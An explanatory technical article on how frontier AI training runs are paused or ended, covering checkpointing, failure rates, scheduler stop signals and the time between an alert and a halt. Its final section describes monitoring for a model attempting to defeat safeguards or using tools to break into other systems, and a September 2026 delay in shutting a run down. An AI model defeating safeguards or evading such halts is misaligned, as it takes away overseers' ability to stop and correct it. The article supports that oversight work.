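# Pausing or terminating a distributed frontier AI training run: how it works technically

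## What is running during a frontier training run, and what does it mean to stop it?

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its day. Most of these models are large language models, programs that predict how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model is a long list of numbers, called weights, which the program uses to compute each prediction. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the predictions.

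The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more and train on trillions of tokens. No single chip could hold such a model or process the data in a lifetime, so developers spread the work over tens of thousands of chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), linked by a very fast network. The run still takes weeks or months.

During that time, its progress is stored in two places. The current version is in the chips' memory, which is lost when the power fails or the program exits. Older versions are on storage as checkpoints, saved copies from which training can continue. Stopping a run is mainly a matter of what happens to the data in each place.

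### One training step

Training advances in steps. In each one the chips process a batch of data, combine their results and change the weights slightly.

For Llama 3 405B, a 405-billion-weight model that Meta released in 2024, a full-size batch held about 16 million tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta divided each batch among 128 groups of 128 GPUs, and each group processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens. Each group also split the model among its GPUs. Some held the early layers and others the later ones, and GPUs that shared a layer each held a piece of it.

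Each group then does a forward pass, running its sequences through the model and measuring how far the predictions are from the real text. Next, a backward pass works through the layers in reverse to compute the gradient, which gives how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the error.

Each group has now computed gradients from only its own share of the data, so the chips add their gradients together and every group ends up with the same total. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta's newer system does this. Each GPU joins a ring with its counterparts in the other groups, sends partial sums to one neighbour and receives them from the other. The exchange overlaps with the backward pass to save time.

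Last comes the update, which a rule called the optimizer carries out. Llama 3 used a common one, AdamW. Leaving out some small corrections, and writing g₁ to g_R for the gradients of the R groups, the arithmetic for each weight w is:

g = g₁ + g₂ + … + g_R

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here η sets the size of the change, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. m and v are running averages of the recent gradients g and of their squares. They make up the optimizer state, which the chips must keep from step to step along with the weights.

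On Meta's largest clusters, a step takes about 20 seconds on average. The state of the run is consistent only at the end of a step, when every group has applied the same total to the same weights. In the middle of a step, the chips hold partial sums, which can be discarded with little loss. In Meta's newer system, if some of a group's chips do not complete the exchange, the group discards the gradients and retries the step, since the weights have not changed yet. A run that stops between steps therefore loses nothing, provided that the contents of memory are saved, and the next such point is only seconds away.

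### Why thousands of chips behave as one machine

Most large runs use synchronous training, in which all chips must finish a step before any can begin the next. Each update uses the sum of the gradients from every group of chips, and a group that went ahead without the full sum would be training a slightly different model from the others.

While training Llama 3, Meta's engineers found that one slow GPU could slow down thousands of others and that a single failure might force the whole job to restart. The communication software also typically needs a complete list of participants when it starts and cannot add or drop one later. Disconnecting one server out of two thousand will therefore ordinarily halt a synchronous job on all of them.

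Developers can loosen this coupling by dividing the job into replicas. A replica is a group of chips that together hold one full copy of the model and train on their own share of the data. Salpekar and colleagues use 10 to 20 replicas, each with thousands of GPUs, and keep each one within a single building or one zone of a building, since messages between buildings take about 30 times as long as messages within a rack. The number of replicas is a compromise. With many small replicas, one broken chip would interrupt less of the run, but every replica needs enough memory for the full weights and optimizer state.

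Llama 3's groups of 128 chips are not replicas in this strict sense, because Meta split the optimizer state across all the groups, so each chip held a slice that no other chip had. In the newer design, each replica has a full copy of the state, so losing a replica reduces computing power but destroys no information.

### Pre-training, reinforcement learning and the many jobs in one run

The step described above belongs to pre-training, in which a model learns to predict an enormous body of text. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes, in what he calls a simplified view, how a developer pre-trains a model on a large unstructured dataset and then elicits its abilities by other means, including reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes the successful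 behaviour more likely. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants. Pachocki adds that progress in algorithms can blur the line between the stages. Stopping reinforcement learning means halting more than one kind of work, because one set of chips generates attempts while another updates the weights.

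Both stages are split into separate jobs. A job is a single launch of the training program, and a run is the whole chain of jobs that train one model. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical pre-training run at the company as having up to five phases: a small-scale warm-up, a long general phase on broad text, a phase with more mathematics, code or images, a phase on very long texts, and sometimes a final phase on selected data. Engineers keep changing the code and data during the run, and each change usually means ending the job and launching another. One model training on 1,000 GPUs went through 28 launches in ten days. Over three months, Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 deliberate restarts across the company's language-model jobs, about 17% of all the incidents they recorded.

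Stopping and restarting a run is thus routine, and developers have done it thousands of times. A pause differs only in that they do not relaunch the run afterwards.

### How large the runs are

Llama 3 405B is the best-documented large training run, though it is no longer recent. It used up to 16,384 GPUs and had a compute budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Wan and colleagues, among others, say the run lasted 54 days, but the full run took longer. Meta describes the 54 days as a snapshot period within pre-training, over which it counted interruptions.

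Two years later Meta's work had moved to about 100,000 GPUs. The paper by Salpekar and colleagues covers a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, which trained a model with some two trillion weights, and a test on 98,000. The test measured how long training stalls after a failure, and it was run only once because repeating it would have cost too much. To check whether their method harms the resulting model, they used 256 GPUs and extrapolated. Their figures are therefore good evidence of how the training system behaves at that size, but weaker evidence of the quality of a model trained that way from start to finish.

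OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, its largest training run to date, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called it OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs and declined to discuss the model's architecture. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips, gave a similar number and mentioned 400,000 more GPUs to come, as reported in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. These figures come from the companies themselves, and they don't show how many of the GPUs ever worked on the same step or how the total divides between pre-training and reinforcement learning.

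Clusters are larger still. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* (2026) puts SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 110,000 accelerators of one Nvidia generation and 440,000 of the next. A cluster can run many jobs at once, so these figures are only an upper limit on the size of any one run there.

### What stopping can mean

The word "stop" covers several outcomes, which differ in what they leave behind.

| Outcome | What survives | Where it survives | What disappears |
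|---|---|---|---|
| Held idle in memory | Everything up to the last finished step | Memory of the chips, plus older checkpoints on storage | Nothing, while the program and the power stay on |
| Graceful halt | Everything up to the last finished step | A fresh checkpoint on storage | The contents of chip memory |
| Abrupt stop | Everything up to the last checkpoint | Storage | All steps since that checkpoint |
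| Termination: abandoned run | The last checkpoint and any earlier ones kept | Storage | The plan to continue |
| Termination: destroyed state | Code, data and earlier models | Outside the run's own files | Weights, optimizer state and records of progress |

A run held idle keeps its program alive on every chip but does not begin the next step. This is the lightest form of stopping and the most fragile. A job that makes no progress looks broken to the monitoring software. Meta's newer system treats a GPU as failed after 60 seconds without a response, and Wan and colleagues mention time limits of 30 or 60 minutes in Nvidia's standard communication software. To hold a job for longer, an operator has to build the hold into the training program or lengthen those limits. Otherwise, automatic recovery may kill and relaunch the job. The chips also remain occupied, and a power cut would stop the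 program abruptly.

In a graceful halt, the job finishes its step, saves a checkpoint and exits, which frees the chips for other work. The checkpoint holds the weights, the optimizer state and the run's position in the data, so a later job can resume the run from that point. A graceful halt requires warning. *TrainMover* (2024), a study of software for handling interruptions, similarly distinguishes planned interruptions, which the system learns of in advance, from unexpected ones, which crash the program without notice.

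An abrupt stop gives the job no time to save, so the next job loads the last checkpoint from storage and repeats the lost steps. Meta's newer system normally writes a checkpoint every 100 steps, so up to 100 steps can be lost. Sudden stops are common but very rarely end a run. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 pre-training, 419 of them unexpected. Automation handled nearly all of them, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

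A training job can end gracefully or abruptly, and either ending can be a pause or a termination, depending on whether the developer later resumes the run. A run that crashes and resumes a month later was paused, and a run that saved its state correctly was still terminated if the developer never resumes it.

Abandonment is the weaker kind of termination because an abandoned run leaves the same files in storage as a paused one. Training could resume from those files as long as someone keeps them and has enough suitable chips, so the developer could reverse its decision after a change of mind or management.

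Destruction removes that possibility by deleting the saved state, and how much is lost depends on which files are deleted. Developers keep more than one checkpoint. Meta, for example, made the final pre-trained Llama 3 by averaging several. Each later stage of training starts from the finished model of the stage before it, so a developer that destroys every file from a reinforcement-learning stage but keeps the pre-trained checkpoint loses only the reinforcement-learning stage and can begin it again the same day. If the developer also destroys the pre-trained weights, along with every copy and every model built on them, it still has the code, the data and the engineers' experience. It could use these to repeat the run, but it would have to redo the whole computation, which for Llama 3 405B was 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

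## How is progress saved, and how much does a sudden stop destroy?

How much work an abrupt stop destroys depends on how often the developer saves and on where the copies are when the run stops.

### What a full checkpoint holds

The run's position in the training data is the smallest of a checkpoint's three parts. Salpekar and colleagues describe how Meta's newer system saves this position at every step, so a recovering replica doesn't skip or repeat any data.

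The weights and optimizer state account for nearly all of the size. With AdamW's two running averages, they come to three numbers per weight. At four bytes each:

size = number of weights × (4 + 4 + 4) bytes

For Llama 3 405B this gives 4,860 GB, the figure in *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling*, a study by the AI research organisation Epoch AI. For a model with two trillion weights, like the one in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, it gives 24 TB. A copy used only to run the model can be much smaller, because it needs no running averages and developers often round its weights to two bytes each, or even one. Two trillion weights then take up 4 TB or 2 TB.

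*TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on checkpointing software, counts 14 bytes per weight, because training programs commonly keep a rounded two-byte copy of the weights for fast arithmetic alongside the precise four-byte one. That would make the larger checkpoint 28 TB. A measurement from the infrastructure company Lablup falls between the two counts. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), its analysis of the training of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights, reports checkpoints of about 1,295 GB each, or 12.7 bytes per weight. The run used 480 GPUs, and Lablup detected 523 saves over 55 days. Storage use grew by about 510 TB in that time, mostly because checkpoint files accumulated.

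### Saving without holding up the run

Each GPU writes the piece of the state it holds, called a shard. A full checkpoint is a set of shards from the same step, and a job cannot resume exactly if any shard is missing. In a run with several replicas, only one of them needs to write the weights and optimizer state. In the Solar Open run, 48 of the 60 servers wrote about 26 GB each per checkpoint and the other 12 wrote about 2 GB.

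The simplest method is to halt the GPUs while the shards are copied from GPU memory, through each server's main memory, to storage. When Wan and colleagues tested this on 16,384 GPUs with a standard training program, each save of a 256-billion-weight model held up training for about 13 seconds, and saving after every step cut training speed to 43% of normal.

Asynchronous saving removes most of the wait. The GPUs copy their state into main memory and resume training while the server sends the copy to storage in the background. In tests of this method published by the PyTorch project, which develops a widely used training library, each save of Llama 3 405B on 432 GPUs at first still delayed training by 18.5 seconds. The developers reduced this to 1.5 seconds, partly by reusing the plan of which GPU writes what and partly by running the upload in a separate process so that it no longer competed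 with the training program. A complete save took about 126 seconds before these changes and about 135 seconds after them. If a run stopped during those two minutes or so, the newest checkpoint would be incomplete and the run would have to go back to the previous one.

ByteDance saves much more often by avoiding remote storage. Its system keeps copies in main memory and on disks in the same server as the GPUs, with backups on other servers. It copies the state out of the GPUs during the forward and backward passes, when the weights are not changing, and the optimizer updates the weights only after the copy is complete. Wan and colleagues report that saving a checkpoint at every step this way slows training by less than 0.9%.

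### Which copies survive which faults

Fast copies are the easiest to lose. Han and colleagues sort faults by how much hardware they take down and match each kind with the nearest copy that survives it. A copy in the server's main memory survives if only the program crashes, a copy in a neighbouring server survives if one server fails, and only remote storage is certain to be available if a whole rack fails. The table extends their scheme to local disks and to a power failure across the cluster, which erases main memory but not disks.

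| Where the copy is | Program crash | Loss of one server | Loss of a rack | Power failure across the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory, same server | Survives | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Main memory, another server | Survives | Survives | Lost if both servers share the rack | Lost |
| Disk, same server | Survives | Out of reach unless the server returns | Out of reach unless the servers return | Survives until power returns |
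| Remote storage | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |

"Remote" storage is storage that servers reach over a network, and it isn't necessarily far away. Solar Open's was a separate set of machines connected to the servers by a dedicated network.

Developers combine these places. Han and colleagues' system frequently saves small, compressed updates in the memory of the server and its neighbour, sends full checkpoints to remote storage less often, and deletes the memory copies only after the remote one is complete. They tested it on just 16 GPUs, so their speed figures are of little use for predicting frontier runs, but developers face the same question of which copy survives which fault at any scale.

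This arrangement suits ordinary faults, which rarely take down much hardware at once. Lockwood (2025), in *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, puts whole-server failures at only about 5% of the failures in Meta's Llama 3 run. In the other cases, a copy on the server's own disk would normally survive. If someone cuts the power to an entire cluster, the copies in memory are lost, and the run has to fall back on its disks and remote storage.

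### How often runs break down, and why

Llama 3's training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, an average of once every 3.1 hours. *TrainMover* gives 2.7 hours for the same job, apparently because it also counts the 47 planned interruptions. The 3.1-hour figure is the better guide to sudden losses, since a planned interruption leaves time to save.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* and Salpekar and colleagues both break the interruptions down by cause. The percentages here are calculated from their counts. Meta reported that faulty GPUs caused 30.1% of the interruptions in the Llama 3 run, but 148 out of 419 is 35%.

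| Cause | Llama 3, up to 16,384 GPUs | Meta's later job, about 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| GPU main memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| PCIe devices (components on a server's internal links) | No such category | 122 (18%) |
| Software bug | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
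| Communication timeout | 7 (2%) | 61 (9%) |
| Silent data corruption and numerical errors | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%) |
| All causes, including those not shown | 419 | 678 |

Meta attributes about 78% of the interruptions in both jobs to hardware, but memory faults replaced faulty GPUs as the largest group. Faulty GPUs fell to fourth, which Salpekar and colleagues credit to work on particular faults and quick removal of bad chips.

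Silent data corruption, in which a chip computes a wrong result without reporting an error, is rare but can undo more than one checkpoint interval of work. A checkpoint saved after such an error contains the error too, so the developer has to go back to an older one. Salpekar and colleagues traced their 37 cases to seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 adjacent weights out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

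The later job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, about 40% fewer than Llama 3's 3.8. With eight GPUs to a server, the later job was interrupted about nine times a day, or once every 2.6 hours. Effective training time, the share of a run's duration that advances the model, was between 95% and 97% in the later job and just over 90% for Llama 3. ByteDance reached 97% in a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs.

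Larger jobs fail more often because they contain more parts. *SPARe* (2026), a paper on fault tolerance at more than 100,000 GPUs, cites earlier measurements in which the mean time between failures was inversely proportional to the number of GPUs. At the later job's rate per GPU, a 100,000-GPU job would fail about every 50 minutes. Epoch AI estimates 30 minutes from the Llama 3 figures. Salpekar and colleagues estimate 18 minutes, nearly three times the failure rate that their own 32,000-GPU job implies. Equipment age may explain some of the gap, since Epoch AI notes that hardware tends to fail more often when it is new.

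### How often to save

Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work lost in a failure but takes more time from training. The usual rule for balancing the two is credited to Young (1974) and Daly (2006). Let T be the checkpoint interval, C the training time lost to each save, and M the mean time between failures.

Each interval costs C, so saving takes up a fraction C/T of the run. Failures can strike at any moment, so on average one strikes halfway through an interval and destroys T/2 of work. There is one failure per M, so this loss takes up a fraction T/(2M). Together:

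overhead ≈ C/T + T/(2M)

The best interval is where the slope of this curve is zero:

−C/T² + 1/(2M) = 0, so T = √(2CM)

At this interval the two overheads are equal and add up to √(2C/M). Doubling or halving the interval raises the total by only a quarter.

Engineers still use the rule. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from faults without replacing hardware, uses it to set the save intervals of the systems it compares. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on the one-trillion-weight model Ling-1T, derives the same formula and gives the run's interval as 48 minutes. The formula would give that interval for, say, one failure a day and a 48-second save.

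The derivation assumes that failures are much rarer than saves. Epoch AI works out an exact version that drops this assumption, and the correction is small even for very large clusters. With a 30-second save and a failure every 18 minutes, it shortens the interval between saves from 4.2 minutes to 3.9. The rule also leaves out the time needed to restart, because each failure adds the same delay whatever the interval. *SPARe* gives a different formula for runs in which restarts account for most of the lost time. With the same save time and failure rate and a ten-minute restart, that formula lengthens the interval to just under six minutes.

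Asynchronous saving upsets a more basic assumption, that a checkpoint is safe as soon as training resumes. The rule has a single save time, C, but an asynchronous save has two times that matter: the short delay to training, and the much longer time D until the copy is complete in storage. *Leto* uses the delay for C, measuring how much longer a step takes when it includes a save. This gives the right balance of costs but understates the loss from a stop. Anyone who stops the run while an upload is in progress sends it back to the previous checkpoint, a whole interval earlier. A random stop has a D/T chance of falling in that period, and the extra loss is T, so the average loss becomes:

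T/2 + D

With PyTorch's delay of 1.5 seconds and Llama 3's failure rate, the rule gives an interval of about three minutes. The average loss is then 1.5 minutes for half the interval plus 2.25 minutes for the upload. With a failure every 18 minutes, the rule gives an interval of less than a minute, so each upload would start before the last one had finished, and storage speed would limit how often the run could save. The delay and upload times come from 432 GPUs and would differ on a frontier cluster with faster storage.

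### What an abrupt stop destroys

The table below applies the classic rule to five cases, assuming that each save pauses training for 30 seconds and is complete when training resumes. The last column is half the save interval multiplied by the number of GPUs. The 1,024-GPU job is one of Meta's, and its failure time comes from *TrainMover*.

| Job | GPUs | Mean time between failures | Best interval | Average loss in an abrupt stop |
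|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open | 480 | 56 hours | 58 minutes | 230 GPU-hours |
| Meta, smaller job | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 22 minutes | 190 GPU-hours |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 14 minutes | 1,900 GPU-hours |
| Meta, later job | 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 13 minutes | 3,300 GPU-hours |
| Meta's estimate for a larger cluster | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 4 minutes | 3,500 GPU-hours |

For Llama 3, the mean time between failures, M, is 54 × 24 / 419 = 3.1 hours, or about 11,100 seconds. The best checkpoint interval is therefore √(2 × 30 × 11,100), or about 820 seconds, just under 14 minutes. For the 100,000-GPU cluster, M is 1,080 seconds and the best interval is about 255 seconds. An abrupt stop there loses about two minutes of work on average, or some 3,500 GPU-hours, which is only about 0.15% of what the cluster does in a day.

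The square root makes the result fairly insensitive to the uncertain failure rate. If the 100,000 GPUs failed every 50 minutes instead of every 18, the best interval would be about seven minutes instead of four. The square root also makes the loss from a stop grow more slowly than the cluster. A cluster with four times as many GPUs fails four times as often and should save twice as often, so a stop destroys only twice as many GPU-hours.

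With a 30-second save and a failure every 18 minutes, however, the cluster would lose 24% of its time to saving and repeated work, before counting any restarts. This overhead is a strong reason to save asynchronously and to keep copies in fast storage close to the GPUs.

### The intervals developers use

In practice, the intervals between saves to remote storage are mostly much longer than four minutes. Lockwood, who works for the storage vendor VAST Data, analysed 85,000 checkpoints from 40 training runs, each on more than 1,024 GPUs. One run, which trained a model with an estimated 800 billion weights, saved a checkpoint every 40 minutes, and each took 3.6 minutes to write. By the formula above, an abrupt stop that left only the remote copies would have destroyed about 24 minutes of that run's work on average.

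VAST sells storage, but Lockwood concludes that even very large runs need only modest storage speeds, which gives customers little reason to buy the fastest systems. The more important limitation is that VAST can observe only the checkpoints that reach its own storage. Lockwood infers that developers also save frequently to the disks inside their servers, but he has no record of those saves. He also had to estimate each model's size from its checkpoints, with an uncertainty of about 15%.

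Other published figures are of the same order. Ling-1T's is 48 minutes, and Wan and colleagues cite 30 minutes or 100 steps as typical for remote storage. In Meta's newer system, the 100 steps between saves take roughly 33 minutes. The four minutes sometimes given for Llama 3 is Epoch AI's calculation of the ideal interval, assuming a 2.5-second save. Lockwood's suggestion of 15 minutes for the same run is also an estimate, based on a tenth of the time between failures.

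Meta can save to remote storage only every 33 minutes, though it estimates a failure every 18 minutes, because a broken replica copies the current state from a healthy one. A run that had to reload the remote checkpoint after every failure would rarely reach the next one. Meta's system keeps the remote checkpoint for restarting the whole system, so stopping every replica abruptly would lose about 17 minutes of work on average, plus any time for an unfinished upload. On 100,000 GPUs that is around 28,000 GPU-hours, eight times the loss that the interval rule suggests. A run that copes well with individual failures can save to remote storage less often, but it then loses more when everything stops together.

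Solar Open is the best check on these calculations because Lablup measured the losses directly. During the main phase of training, the interval between saves was 133.5 minutes, against an ideal of 44.9. Twenty-three sessions ended abnormally and lost 22.6 hours in total. The average loss was 0.98 hours, close to the expected 1.1 hours, which is half the interval. Lablup calculates that saving and lost work together took up 2.2% of the main phase; the ideal interval would have reduced this to about 1.3%. In the last phase, the interval was 81.5 minutes, and the share of time taken up by saving and lost work was within 0.1 percentage points of the minimum.

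These intervals come from companies that write papers about their training systems, developers that release their models openly, and suppliers. None comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, probably in part because of commercial secrecy. Anyone who knows the size of a checkpoint can use Lockwood's method to estimate the number of weights in the model, which many developers keep secret, and an interval gives some indication of how reliable a cluster is. A developer may also have no single interval to publish. Solar Open's interval changed twice as its training moved to longer texts, and a developer that saves to memory, disk and remote storage has a different interval for each.

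These averages assume that the stop comes at a random moment. An operator who can choose the moment loses less work. In the Solar Open run, operators ended some sessions shortly after a checkpoint and lost only three to six minutes of work. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) compares the logs of two runs. The first, an early large run, lost substantial progress each time it went back to a checkpoint. For the second, a 123-billion-weight model trained a month later, the engineers shortened the checkpoint interval and added a graceful halt, and the losses fell.

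## How is a halt carried out, and what does it cost?

For a graceful halt, the training program has to save its state, and the job scheduler, which assigns machines to jobs and starts and ends them, has to give it time to do so. Two widely used schedulers are Slurm, from scientific supercomputing, and Kubernetes, from cloud computing. Neither can save a training run by itself, because neither has any information about the weights or optimizer state.

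### From the order to the stop signal

A halt starts when an operator or an automatic rule orders a scheduler such as Slurm to end the job. Slurm passes the order to every server in the job and sends the processes there SIGTERM, a signal that requests an orderly exit. A signal is a short message that the operating system delivers to a running program, and a program can respond to SIGTERM by running clean-up code. If any process is still running after an interval called the grace period, Slurm sends SIGKILL, to which no program can respond. The operating system then ends the process and frees its memory.

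Slurm's default grace period is 30 seconds, and administrators can raise it to 65,533 seconds, or about 18 hours.

Kubernetes manages programs in units called pods, and a large training job usually runs one pod per server. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, after an order to delete a pod, the cluster marks it as terminating in its central records and sets a deadline. An agent on the server runs a preparatory script, if the developer has supplied one, and then sends SIGTERM to the pod's main process. The default grace period of 30 seconds covers both the script and the program's own clean-up, though a script that overruns gets two more seconds. Kubernetes then sends SIGKILL to any processes still running and removes the pod from its records.

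A halt can become abrupt at this stage even if the operator did nothing wrong. Kubernetes sends SIGTERM only to the main process, which is often a small launcher that started the training program. If the launcher doesn't pass the signal on, training continues until SIGKILL ends it. Under Slurm, a program without clean-up code for SIGTERM exits when it arrives.

Slurm also ends jobs automatically to make room for higher-priority ones. The Slurm guide in Debian's software archive describes a separate grace period for these cases. The default is zero, so a long run that shares a cluster with higher-priority work gets no grace period unless an administrator changes the setting.

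### The last checkpoint

A stop signal doesn't reach every server at the same moment. If one server stopped after step 1,000 while the others had begun step 1,001, the others would wait for gradients that never came. To prevent this, the chips usually exchange one extra number at the end of each step, showing whether any of them has received a stop signal. If one has, they all stop after the same step.

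The job then saves its state, and 30 seconds is far too short for that at frontier scale. Finishing a 20-second step can leave only 10 seconds for the save, so a 24 TB checkpoint would have to reach storage at 2.4 TB per second. The complete saves measured by PyTorch and Lockwood took between two and four minutes, so the grace period has to be at least about four minutes, and a careful operator would allow more. Operators can also avoid the deadline. Slurm can send a job a different signal without cancelling it, and the program can respond by saving and waiting. The operator cancels the job only after the checkpoint is safe.

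A job that saves checkpoints asynchronously has to wait for the background upload to finish before it shuts down, because the copy in main memory disappears when the processes exit. Copies on the servers' own disks aren't enough either if other jobs are about to take over those servers.

The job then has to verify the checkpoint before it exits, while the chips still hold the original data and can rewrite a bad shard. Before writing its shard, each server can compute a checksum, a short number derived from the data, and then compare it with the checksum of what storage received. One coordinating process also checks that every shard has arrived and belongs to the same training step. The most thorough test is to load the checkpoint and train for a few steps.

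Finally, the processes exit and the scheduler marks the servers as free, though a few may not come free on time. In *Job not ending with signals*, a 2022 exchange on SchedMD's support site, SchedMD explains a log in which Slurm sent SIGTERM to a job and SIGKILL just under 30 seconds later, but the job still hadn't ended a minute after that. This can happen when a process is stuck inside the operating system, for example while waiting for storage that doesn't respond. In *How to update UnkillableStepTimeout?* (2025), the Slurm user wkudo reported that Slurm had taken servers out of service after such failures. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has about 12,500 servers, so an operator should expect some of them to need attention. These servers are released late, but they can't continue the run by themselves.

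### Keeping the job from starting again

Schedulers are normally designed to keep work running, so an operator who wants a pause has to override this. By default, Slurm puts a batch job back in the queue after a server fails or a more urgent job displaces it, so a run halted by disconnecting a few servers could start again on others. Similarly, deleting only a Kubernetes pod that belongs to a larger workload usually causes the software managing that workload to create a replacement, so the operator has to delete or shrink the workload itself.

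Slurm can give a displaced job a grace period and still return it to the queue. SchedMD confirmed this in reply to devops@stability.ai (2023), in *preemption grace timeout*, and acknowledged that its own manual had wrongly suggested otherwise. An administrator can also choose an exit code, the number a program returns when it ends, that makes Slurm requeue the job but hold it until a person releases it. A training program could pause this way by saving its progress and then returning that code.

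### When the job gets no time to save

An abrupt stop ends the processes without the steps that normally follow a stop order. It can result from a power cut, a crash, or an operator setting the grace period to zero.

If the stop reaches only some of the servers, the rest may not exit immediately. By default, Slurm lets a job's other processes continue after one crashes. In a synchronous job, those processes do no useful work but occupy their GPUs until the communication software times out.

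Force-deleting a pod in Kubernetes removes it from the central records immediately, without waiting for the server to confirm that its processes have ended. For a short time, the program can still be running after the job has disappeared from the records. An operator who needs to know that a run has stopped therefore has to check the servers as well as the scheduler.

The worst moment for an abrupt stop is during a save. Thousands of GPUs are writing shards at that point, and some will have finished while others have not. A job that loaded this mixture would either fail or, worse, resume from a damaged model. Saving systems guard against this with a few simple rules:

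- Write each checkpoint to a new location and keep the previous one until the new one is complete.
- Write a small completion record last, after every server has confirmed that its shard is in storage.
- When restarting, ignore any checkpoint that has no completion record or whose checksums don't match.

With these rules, a stop at any point leaves either the new checkpoint or the old one usable. This can fail if the storage equipment confirms a write while the data is still in its memory, where a power cut would erase it. The program therefore has to request a flush to permanent storage before it writes the completion record.

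Salpekar and colleagues use the same all-or-nothing principle to decide whether a replica keeps or retries a training step after a failure. One GPU checks whether all the others have finished, and if any has not, the replica retries the step. This pattern is called two-phase commit, and databases have used it for decades to keep machines consistent when any of them may fail.

### Deciding and acting

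These mechanisms take seconds or minutes, but deciding to use them can take much longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives unusually specific times for this decision. OpenAI's automated monitoring looks for signs such as unauthorized access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring flagging a concern. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it goes to the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

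So up to an hour can pass between the first sign and the order to stop, even when everyone follows the rules. The alert time is only a target, and neither half-hour begins until the monitoring detects something. The monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which the more capable models use tools. For Astra, it covers all tool use by the model.

OpenAI has since shortened the time it takes to act. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure and can stop them. OpenAI reports that it halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. This figure covers only the generation of output. Saving a checkpoint and releasing the machines take additional time.

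| What takes the time | How long |
|---|---|
| Alert, once monitoring brings up a concern (OpenAI's target) | Up to 30 minutes |
| Staff check for a false alarm (OpenAI's limit) | Up to 30 minutes |
| Control Room halts model output after the decision | Up to 35 seconds |
| Current training step finishes (Meta's average step) | Up to about 20 seconds |
| Full checkpoint reaches remote storage (PyTorch, Lockwood) | About 2 to 4 minutes |
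| Slurm and Kubernetes wait before SIGKILL (default) | 30 seconds |

Faster shutdown tools help little if staff are unsure whether to use them. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that in September 2026 a run continued for about two and a half hours before staff shut it down manually, even though a reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

An alternative is to halt first and investigate afterwards, holding the run idle in memory to avoid both a save and a restart. On 100,000 GPUs, a half-hour hold uses 50,000 GPU-hours, or $100,000 at $2 each. Ten false alarms a month would cost $1 million, about 0.7% of the cluster's monthly cost at that price. Whether that is worth paying depends mainly on what the model could do in that half-hour if it kept running. It may not be worth it for a pre-training run that only reads text, because the next few dozen steps will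 hardly change the model and an operator can discard them later. A model that is using tools to break into another system could do real damage in that time, and going back to an earlier checkpoint wouldn't undo it.

### Lost work and idle machines

The figures below assume 100,000 GPUs at the same price of 2 dollars per GPU-hour, so the costs of a halt can be compared directly.

| What the halt uses up or destroys | GPU-hours | Cost |
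|---|---|---|
| Graceful halt: a 30-second save | 830 | $1,700 |
| Abrupt stop, with a save every 4 minutes | 3,500 | $7,000 |
| Abrupt stop, with a save every 33 minutes | 28,000 | $56,000 |
| The same, if the stop comes just before the next save | 56,000 | $111,000 |
| One hour of training that the developer later discards | 100,000 | $200,000 |
| 11 days with every GPU idle | 26,400,000 | $52,800,000 |

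The four-minute interval is the calculated optimum, and the 33-minute interval is Meta's own for remote storage. The losses from an abrupt stop are averages, except in the row for a stop just before the next save.

OpenAI's September 2026 pause can have lasted at most about eleven days. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Russian-language outlet The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. In a pause of that length, idle hardware costs about 7,500 times as much as the work an abrupt stop destroys with four-minute saves, and nearly 500 times as much as the worst-case loss with Meta's interval. If a stop destroys two minutes of training, the idle cost matches the cost of the lost work after two minutes. With Meta's interval, this takes 17 minutes on average and 33 at worst. A full day of idling costs 4.8 million dollars, and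 by then the way the run stopped has little effect on the total. A developer has good reasons to prefer a graceful halt, such as a verified checkpoint, but saving money is a minor one.

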